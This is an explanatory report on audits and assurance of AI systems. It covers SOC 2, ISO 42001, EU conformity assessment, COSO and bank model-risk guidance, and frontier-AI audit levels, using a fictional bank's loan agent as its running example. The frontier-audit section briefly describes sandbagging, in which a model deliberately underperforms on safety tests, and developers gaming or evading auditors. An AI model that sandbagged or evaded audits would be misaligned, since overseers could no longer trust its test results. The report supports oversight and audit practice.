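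A type 2 report is therefore much stronger evidence, but it goes out of date. If the bank reads the report in early December, it has no evidence for the five months since June, and the developer may well have released a new model in that time. The bank should ask what has changed and test any new version itself.

The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy (Mondaq, *AI in SOC 2 Audits*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A developer whose report covers only security may protect its model well from intruders but still supply one that misreads bank statements. Processing integrity is closer to the bank's concern because it covers whether a system processes information completely and accurately. KPMG expects forthcoming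 changes to modernise the criteria for technologies such as AI.

### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its development or use of AI. A certified organisation must assess AI risks and possible effects on people, choose controls, set objectives, carry out internal audits and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on using AI systems in line with their intended purpose, which is directly relevant to limits on use. The organisation may leave out controls if it can justify the omission.

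ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers. They need auditors who understand AI and its risks, which should make it harder for a certifier of, say, office quality systems to start approving AI companies without that knowledge. They must also allow enough time for each audit and follow the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, which require impartiality, yearly surveillance audits and a recertification audit every three years.

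Certifying a management system and giving an opinion on controls involve different tests. Suppose 3% of the loan agent's approvals are wrong and the bank's tolerance is 2%. A practitioner who tested the bank's claim to have stayed within 2% would have to give a qualified or adverse opinion. An ISO certifier would check whether the bank had measured the error rate, noticed that it was too high, told senior management and begun to fix the problem. If so, the bank could keep its certificate.

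It is sensible to judge an organisation by its management system, because every model makes some errors and a good management system finds them. But a borrower can learn very little from the certificate about whether the agent will treat their application correctly. A certificate usually gives little more than the standard, the dates and a short description of the scope, while a SOC 2 type 2 report lists the controls, the CPA's tests and the deviations.

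### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, providers do this assessment themselves, with no outside inspection. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. A bank that built its own loan agent for sole traders would therefore assess its own compliance.

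Outside bodies have a larger role in some other areas. If providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, do not fully apply the relevant European standards, they need an assessment from a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated to carry out such assessments. For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in existing product law, which often involves a notified body.

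For the listed uses, the start date is the same as for deployers' duties, which is 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text or December 2027 at the latest under the Commission's proposed postponement. For AI in regulated products, the dates are 2 August 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the assessment under either timetable, because the Act also has requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight.

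### One control, from specification to audit step

Auditors still need more specific criteria for AI agents. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published audit guidelines for its catalogue of AI controls, with versions for different kinds of company. The bank's auditor would use *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), and the developer's auditor would use *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

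The catalogue's control AIS-11 has a specification of five words: "Establish security boundaries for agents." By itself, this is hardly easier to test than "use responsibly". The audit steps for customers make it more concrete. The auditor checks that:

- the bank's acceptable-use policy covers agents, and staff know about it
- employees receive training on the risks of agents before they use them
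- the bank approves each agent tool on the basis of a documented risk assessment
- the bank monitors its agents for policy violations and unexpected behaviour
- suppliers have to document their products' agent features and the controls on them.

For the step on approvals, the auditor could compare the loan agent's risk assessment with its actual permissions. Suppose the assessment covers requesting documents and approving loans, but the agent's account can also edit customer records. The agent then has more access than the bank approved. The guideline calls for a review of the approval process but does not mention this comparison, so an auditor who followed only its wording might miss the problem.

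The developer's auditor first checks whether the model can act as an agent, for example by planning actions or calling other software. The auditor then inspects the model's built-in safeguards, such as refusals, and confirms that the developer has told customers about restrictions on agent use. Finally, the auditor checks whether the developer monitors for signs of misuse, such as abnormal spikes in usage, and improves its safeguards in response.

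The two audits are most useful together. If the developer warns in its documents against letting the model make credit decisions without human review, the bank's auditor should ask why the loan agent approves loans alone. Neither set of steps for AIS-11 specifies how much monitoring is enough or how many unapproved tools would amount to a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, so two auditors could still disagree. Its control on sandboxing, which means running AI tools in isolated environments, is more exact. The auditor obtains a full inventory, checks it against other records, selects a sample according to risk and examines evidence of security tests.

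### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a joint venture of five US professional bodies, including the AICPA and the IIA. Many companies use its 2013 framework to judge their controls over financial reporting. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's five components and 17 principles to generative AI and sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does. The loan agent would fall under several types, including extracting data, processing transactions and making judgements.

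COSO's basic advice is to treat a model's output as a claim that needs validation. In one example, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exceptions. All other entries go to a person. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several people, a record of the evidence, and a sample of later entries to confirm that the agent is still accurate.

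These controls address what COSO calls "threshold creep", in which a company automates too much by lowering its threshold. A manager might lower the loan agent's referral threshold from 70 to 65 in spring and to 60 in autumn, and each change would look small. COSO's controls would require the manager to get other people's agreement each time, and sampling might show that the additional approvals contained more errors.

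COSO also distinguishes financial controls that rely on AI from those that do not. If a manager approves an accounting entry using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs full evidence that it works, including records of the prompt, settings and model version. If someone repeats the work on all or a sample of the entries, the company may need less evidence. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who decides a doubtful case from the agent's summary alone is relying on the agent, even though a person makes the decision.

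One of COSO's case examples shows why a good average result is not enough. A legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI is accurate on clean documents but much worse on scanned faxes, so a person reviews the faxes with uncertain results. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software then makes the results worse again. Quarterly monitoring reveals the decline, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, bad results could have gone unnoticed for up to three months, which would be too long for a system that approves 40 loans a week.

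A practitioner could not use all of the guidance as criteria without more work, although COSO calls it "audit-ready". COSO suggests measures such as the rate at which staff reverse the AI's entries, but leaves each company to set the acceptable level. It also suggests that companies may increasingly judge AI by tolerances for several qualities at once, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage. For the loan agent, the bank would have to set a number for each tolerance before an outsider could test it.

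### Leaving out the risky part

Critics object that the organisation can choose a scope that excludes its worst problems. The bank could ask for an opinion on its $50,000 payment block, which is simple and nearly always works, and leave out the agent's reading of bank statements, where most of the errors occur. It could then advertise an unmodified opinion on "loan agent controls".

Brown (2026), in *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust*, reports the view of Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, that no single audit can address every risk in a model, so auditors have to choose which risks to cover. She also says organisations are devising their own frameworks because AI auditing lacks standard ones. A bank that chooses both the scope and the criteria of its audit can use either choice to avoid an unfavourable finding.

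The profession has rules against the worst restrictions on scope. Under IAASB standards, practitioners must normally refuse an assurance engagement if they believe the client's restrictions would leave them unable to reach a conclusion. When an engagement covers only part of a subject, they may consider why the client left out the rest and whether the client is hiding more important parts with worse results. The report may also need to state that it does not cover the whole subject. The Cloud Security Alliance tells the developer's auditor to confirm that outside audits cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It tells the bank's auditor to check that the bank does not rely solely on its suppliers' audits.

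These rules help a conscientious practitioner resist a misleading scope, but they leave much to judgement, and the bank can look for a less demanding firm. Readers also have to protect themselves. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* urges heads of information security to look beyond the certificate when a supplier hands them a SOC 2 report. A bank has staff who can do this, but a shopkeeper applying for a loan does not. A legal minimum scope would protect the shopkeeper better. For instance, the law could require any published opinion on a lending agent to cover its error rate.

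### Rewarding paperwork

Another objection is that written criteria reward organisations for producing documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's steps for customers' agents partly support this. Four of the five concern policies, training, approvals and suppliers' documents. The fifth, on monitoring, does concern what the agents do, but the auditor only has to check that the bank monitors them, not look at what the bank found. A bank with excellent documents could therefore do well in the audit even if its agent was inaccurate.

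Accountants can reply that good assurance work, such as a type 2 report, tests whether controls worked. COSO says records should aim for "traceability, not paperwork" and be in proportion to the risk. Some records are essential, because an auditor who does not know which model version wrongly approved a loan cannot tell whether the error could happen again.

Practice may fall short of these standards. The Journal of Accountancy reports that some CPAs fear technology vendors who promise faster and cheaper SOC reports are damaging the reports' credibility. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA has told firms to adapt their tests to each organisation. The AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews involving SOC 2 work, in which accountants check other firms' engagements, starting on 1 June 2026. Closer review should discourage firms from reusing the same report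 for every client, though the review happens after customers have relied on the reports.

The best way to prevent a bank from passing an audit on paperwork alone is to include results in the criteria. If the bank has to show that no more than 2% of the agent's approvals were wrong, good files cannot make up for an error rate of 6%. ISO, COSO and the Cloud Security Alliance do not set such a figure for lending agents, and a single figure would not suit every lender, so the bank has to set its own. An outside practitioner can tell investors whether the bank stayed within the 2% limit, but investors who want to know whether that limit is low enough need to see how the bank chose it.

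## The case for technical audits with deep access

An auditor with full access to the fictional bank can still know little about the model behind its loan agent, because the model's developer holds the safety tests, the logs of attempted misuse and the unreleased versions. Supporters of technical audits want independent experts to examine all of this at the developer and to test the safeguards by trying to defeat them.

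Supporters of deep access start from how safeguards fail. A loan officer usually skips a check out of haste or carelessness, so last year's failures are a fair guide to next year's. A safeguard against misuse, however, faces people who are trying to defeat it. Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop its model from forging bank statements, and the year's log shows no forgeries. The filter may be strong, few fraudsters may have tried it, or some may have succeeded without triggering it. An auditor could not tell which from the log, even after reading every entry. A fraudster who finds a way through can also share it, so a failure rate measured in May could be far too low by June.

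The model's behaviour can make a record misleading too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test and so stays below a safety threshold. The developer would have recorded the test accurately, but the model would be more dangerous than its score suggests.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party's verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and its evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. A system counts as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The proposal mainly concerns models that the developer keeps on its own computers, since anyone can already inspect a model available for download.

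The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The researchers checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

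The paper's main argument about scope is that auditors should judge the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the developer's overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. It describes four ways this can happen:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the best-known chatbot, while a version for one large customer runs with weaker safeguards.
- Configuration drift: after the audit, the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, so the conclusion no longer fits the product.
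- Unsafe combinations: each part passes its own test, but the parts are dangerous together, for example when a chatbot's model becomes part of an agent that controls other software.
- Mismatched security: the public product is well protected, but the files that contain the model are not. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Records of hardware use can reveal a model that the developer did not mention. Examining governance helps auditors decide how far to trust the developer's documents, since a risk assessment is less credible if its writer needed the release to go ahead.

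Brundage and colleagues say that when a company builds on a frontier model, as the bank does, an audit of the company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. The bank's auditor still has to test the loan agent, which the developer's auditor may never see.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit report is easier to interpret if it says what the auditor had to assume. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on trust.

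| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor takes on trust | Possible from (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says, including whether practice matches the documents | Already possible |
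| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That those areas are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; extensive continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
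| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

The forecasts for the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon after the paper appeared, and the researchers called both uncertain.

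The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at present. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives little help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditor runs separate tests for about three weeks and might report finding no evidence of reliable help with novel attacks. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads the record of the release decision and asks staff how they reached it. The auditor then compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model that was tested.

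An AAL-2 auditor could still miss a second, undisclosed model. At AAL-3, the auditor would look for one by accounting for the developer's computing power. Suppose the developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, and declared training, research and customer use add up to 82. The auditor would ask whether the other 18 units went unused because chips were idle or under repair, or were used to train an undisclosed model.

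AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. The paper suggests the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year had a system within three months of the best. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. They also describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time, so meeting the AAL-2 goal would require the leading companies to accept more scrutiny than any of them had yet had.

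The names of the levels could mislead people. The researchers concede that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but a customer who reads that a model has passed a "frontier AI audit" may not ask which level it passed. The researchers also call their levels preliminary sketches, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same work reached AAL-2.

### Judging whether a safeguard is sufficient

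Whatever the level, the auditor needs a method for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for developers, and an auditor can check each one.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy that forbids forging financial documents becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from obtaining usable forgeries. The requirement should also specify what kinds of people the safeguards have to stop, because a filter that stops a lone amateur may not stop an organised gang.

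Next, the developer lists its safeguards. Some, such as output filters, stop a person who is using the system from getting harmful results. Others, such as identity checks, keep that person from using the system at all. A third group, such as regular filter updates, keeps the rest effective over time. The principles do not cover protection against theft of the model, so an auditor of the whole company has to examine that separately.

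The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This includes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, which can cover the safeguards together or one at a time. Developers can also run fixed sets of test requests or use other AI systems to search for weaknesses. The AI Security Institute considers it important that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

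The developer then plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways to defeat safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards, and writes down its reasons so that outsiders can criticise them.

This last decision needs an estimate of the remaining risk. In AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with outside researchers, red-teamers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts the result into a model of how many real people would make that effort and how much harm they could do. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make the developer's model forge a bank statement:

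| How long they keep trying | People | Share who succeed | Expected forgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Up to a day | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Up to a week | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 62 |

If the developer decided in advance to accept no more than 100 successful forgers a year, the safeguard is sufficient on these figures. But the most persistent 5% account for nearly half of the successes. If red-teamers had stopped after a day and the developer had applied their 10% success rate to everyone who persists longer, the estimate would have been 37 successful forgers a year.

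The auditor should test every input to the estimate. If 20 red-teamers each spent a day on the safeguard and all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 14%, as with a sample of 20 clean loan files. That figure also assumes the red-teamers are as skilled as real fraudsters. The number of people who try to get past the safeguard is harder to know. If it were 2,000, the expected total would be 124, which is above the accepted level.

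The estimate can also go out of date quickly. Suppose somebody publishes a new method a month after release, and the success rates rise to 20%, 50% and 90%. The expected total becomes 140 + 125 + 45 = 310 a year. The AI Security Institute therefore wants developers to keep measuring risk while people are using the model, for example by paying outsiders who report new weaknesses. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguard or restricts access. An auditor can check whether the developer has made that decision before and how many days it took.

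Auditors also need to test again when the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and lapse when any of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

Developers may also be able to make the case for safety by showing that a model is incapable of causing the harm even without safeguards, or that society can cope with it. For example, if the bank collected statements directly from each applicant's own bank, a forged statement would be useless against the loan agent, however easily a fraudster could make one.

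### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier developers mostly require them to disclose how they use outside assessors. This is much weaker than requiring an audit, because a company can comply by reporting that it used outside assessors very little.

| Law or code | Disclosure of outside assessment | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | Not required | Not required |
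| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| EU general-purpose AI code, for companies that follow it | Required | Required, with two exceptions | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that have annual revenues above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

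SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the company's disclosures some weight. But if nobody outside the company checks them, the state may learn of a false one only from an employee or after an accident. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without third-party verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It adds that the law does not require a company's commitments to be sufficient, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

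A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of the state's law that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The final law omits this requirement, which would have started in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes how New York adopted an audit requirement and then dropped it. The RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, required an annual independent compliance audit and publication of a redacted report. Amendments in March 2026 removed the audit and kept disclosure duties much like California's. They also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, including rules on further reporting or publication. The office could probably ask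 for more detail about outside evaluations, but whether it could bring back an audit that legislators had just removed is less clear.

US law extends beyond California and New York. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, credits three states with preparing the way for audits of frontier models.

The EU code requires more, but companies choose whether to follow it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has had power to enforce against them since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories must test a model for the most serious risks themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it.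 They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as another that meets the code's conditions, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also requires signatories to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and to test them in more depth the more their decision to accept a risk depends on them. This resembles the auditor's idea of a control relied on. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

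These duties concern tests of the model. For the company's wider risk management, the European Commission expects internal assurance, with outside assurance only "as appropriate".

These rules may soon change. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports an accord under which leading AI companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord is not a law. The companies set January dates for control standards, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes a new state bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* covers a federal one.

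### Cost and confidentiality

Critics say deep audits cost too much. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from such spending.

The fees look small relative to the companies' revenue. If a developer puts out a major release about every 110 days, an AAL-1 audit of each release would cost about $1 million to $2 million a year in total. That is at most 0.4% of $500 million, the revenue at which California counts a developer as large. Delay may be a greater burden than the fees. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and 20 business days is about a quarter of the time between releases. An AAL-2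 audit takes months and could end after the developer has replaced the model, though its findings about the company's practices would stay relevant for longer.

A careful developer that pays for audits could also fall behind rivals that do not. A legal requirement would remove this disadvantage. Without one, the paper suggests that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. That would not cover developers that sell nothing to governments.

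Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because an auditor who can study a model closely might leak it or become a target for thieves. The paper proposes having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and dividing sensitive material so that few people see all of it. Companies considering a merger already use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. Software can also help protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested such software with Anthropic and the UK institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

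Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the developer. If engineers see the questions, they can train the next model to answer them, and the following audit will overstate its safety. Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to deny access. The paper says auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence.

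### Too few auditors and immature tests

A frontier audit needs experts in AI, security and governance, and sometimes in fields such as biology. Few organisations employ all of them. California's draft start date of 2030 and the EU code's exception for companies that search for an evaluator but can't find one suggest that lawmakers and regulators expected a shortage. If demand grows faster than the supply of experts, companies may get audits that are described as deep but are not.

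Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations and take responsibility for the whole result. They also want an accreditation scheme and extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. A small firm might still refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if one lawsuit could cost far more than its fee. The paper therefore proposes legal protection for auditors who follow best practice. This protection would need careful drafting so that an accident does not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability.

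More auditors would not fix weak tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people.

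It is easier to show that a safeguard fails than that it works. A red-teamer who gets past it has found a real weakness, even if the test was crude. Technical audits are therefore already useful for finding faults, but much less reliable as proof that a model is safe. An auditor can make a passing result more informative by reporting how long the team tried, what access it had and which kinds of attack it left out.

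The lack of agreed criteria is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. If auditors use a developer's own policies instead, the developer may be able to rewrite them. An auditor can report that skilled testers needed a week to defeat a safeguard, but there is no accepted standard for whether a week is long enough.

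## The case for proportion and examiner judgement over fixed standards

In 2026 US bank regulators decided against a fixed standard for AI controls. They think banks and models differ too much, and AI changes too fast, for one detailed standard to suit every case. They want each bank to match its controls to its own risks, and they leave examiners to judge whether the controls are good enough. Most auditors would prefer a published pass mark, such as how long a safeguard must hold out against skilled testers.

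Trust in examiners' judgement predates AI. In a speech, the OCC (2024) described supervision as a craft that takes curiosity, critical thinking and good judgement. It partly credited examiners' work on ageing bank computer systems for banks' resilience in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The example is fair, although the agency was praising its own staff. Examiners do not need a rule that names a particular piece of software to ask how a bank would cope if that software failed.

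### Why detailed expectations can misfire

A fixed standard can spread effort evenly over models that carry very different risks. Suppose the fictional bank has 80 models, and a rule requires a full validation of each one every year, at 20 working days apiece. That comes to 1,600 days. If ten of the models account for nearly all the possible losses, the bank could spend 80 days on each of those and five on each of the others:

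(10 × 80) + (70 × 5) = 1,150 days

The bank saves 450 days, and the ten important models get four times as much attention as before.

The regulators' April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, follows this reasoning. The Federal Reserve wants banks to judge a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

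The saving depends on accurate ratings. If the bank wrongly puts an important model among the 70, validators spend five days on it instead of 20 and are less likely to discover the mistake. The bank is therefore relying on the rating as a control, and an auditor has to test it like any other.

Detailed standards also go out of date. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Suppose a rule required yearly validation and the developer updated the loan agent's model every four months. The bank could obey the rule and still run two unvalidated versions a year. Under the same rule, a small bank whose scoring formula had not changed since 2020 would pay every year for a validation with little new to find. In 2025, the OCC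 told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

The regulators' supporters add that detailed guidance turns into a checklist. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog and therefore weak evidence, says examiners treated the 2011 guidance this way and formally criticised banks for gaps such as missing paperwork on independent validation. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but gives no figures for the old guidance's costs or the losses it prevented. It is plausible that the checklists' costs exceeded the losses they prevented, but the regulators have not shown this.

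### The scope and legal force of SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the guidance together on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may also need it if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does business beyond traditional community banking.

Total assets are a rough guide to model risk. Suppose a conventional scoring model approves $100 million of loans a year. That is about 0.3% of assets at a $30 billion bank but 10% at a $1 billion bank. If the model were faulty, it could do far more damage to the smaller bank, which is less likely to follow the guidance. The exception for complex models would help only if the bank or its examiner decided that it applied.

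The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. Only complex quantitative methods now count, and they must draw on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it covered mathematical theories too. The new text leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. If the fictional bank's loan agent also consulted a statistical credit score, the parts of its lending process would divide like this:

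| Part of the process | Under SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical score that predicts default | Yes | It applies statistical theory to produce an estimate |
| Loan agent | No | The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI |
| $50,000 payment block | No | It is a fixed rule |
| Spreadsheet that works out the yearly cap | Probably not | It does simple arithmetic, although the 2% error rate in it is a statistical estimate |

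SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI but still applies to other AI models, such as a machine-learning score for fraud. An auditor who used only SR 26-2 as criteria would therefore examine the credit score closely and leave out the agent that approves the loans.

The agencies state that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They cite 2021 regulations that set out the same principle for supervisory guidance in general, so the 2011 text was legally no more binding in its last five years than the new one is. But an examiner could point to a specific sentence in the old text, and a bank that wanted good relations with its supervisor would probably comply.

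The OCC withdrew several more detailed documents at the same time, including the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. An auditor of the bank's credit score therefore loses guidance written for that kind of model. Many banks' policies also cite the withdrawn documents as their authority, according to RiskTemplate, so an auditor may find a bank following a policy whose stated basis is no longer in force. The auditor can still use the policy as criteria if the bank chooses to keep it.

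In April the agencies also promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information (a formal call for comments) on model risk and banks' use of AI. It is unclear whether they have. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside federal model-risk guidance. A call for comments would not change that by itself, but it could give the agencies evidence on how banks control their agents.

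### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In a May report, the OCC warned that AI was transforming the cyber threats to banks. The law firm Goodwin then predicted guidance on governance in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC issued that guidance on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to cover the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

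The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what could follow if its output or action is unfit for the purpose.
- Control: what prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- Resilience: how the bank would detect and contain a failure, recover from it and keep critical services running.
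- Assurance: what evidence there is that the controls continue to work.

The purpose pillar contains the items on permitted use that a bank may document before it deploys a system. For the risk pillar, the OCC suggests classifying each use by its consequences and by how much the bank lets the system decide, and it includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster list the factors a bank could consider. The table applies six of them to the loan agent and to a tool that drafts internal memos:

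| Factor | Loan agent | Memo tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong result | A loan the borrower cannot repay | A confusing memo |
| Reversibility | Low once the bank has paid out | High, because someone can rewrite the memo |
| Autonomy | Approves loans alone | A person reads every draft |
| Permissions | Can commit up to $50,000 at a time | Can only write text |
| Data sensitivity | Applicants' accounts and bank statements | Depends on the memo |
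| Links to other systems | The payment system acts on its approvals | None |

The agent belongs in a higher tier than the memo tool even if both run on the same developer's model. But a tool's tier can go out of date. If staff let the memo tool send its drafts to customers, it gains autonomy and the possible consequences become more serious. The OCC suggests that a bank may reassess a use after a material change. An auditor can compare the date of the last assessment with the log of changes to the tool's permissions.

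The factors have no fixed weights, so a lending manager who wants light controls could stress that the agent's loans are small and say little about its autonomy. An auditor could ask several people to separately classify the same ten uses. If their answers differ widely, the tiers depend too much on who assigns them.

The assurance pillar covers testing, documentation, third-party risk, and internal audit with independent challenge. It is close to what auditors call operating effectiveness. Internal audit has a firmer place as part of a named pillar than it has in SR 26-2, where the agencies discuss it only for banks that already include it in model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

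This flexibility can lead to more work or less. The OCC would let banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to how fast a system changes and how much its answers vary. One bank might test its loan agent after every update. Another might decide that independent testers are too slow for a model that changes so often, and have the lending department run the tests instead. Both could cite the same passage, and an examiner would have to see that only the first had strengthened its control.

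The OCC suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. This is useful for the loan agent, which could have approved every application it received one afternoon and still have its 2% average error rate. The OCC gives no figure for how rare or harmful such an event would have to be.

### Guidance that sets no expectations

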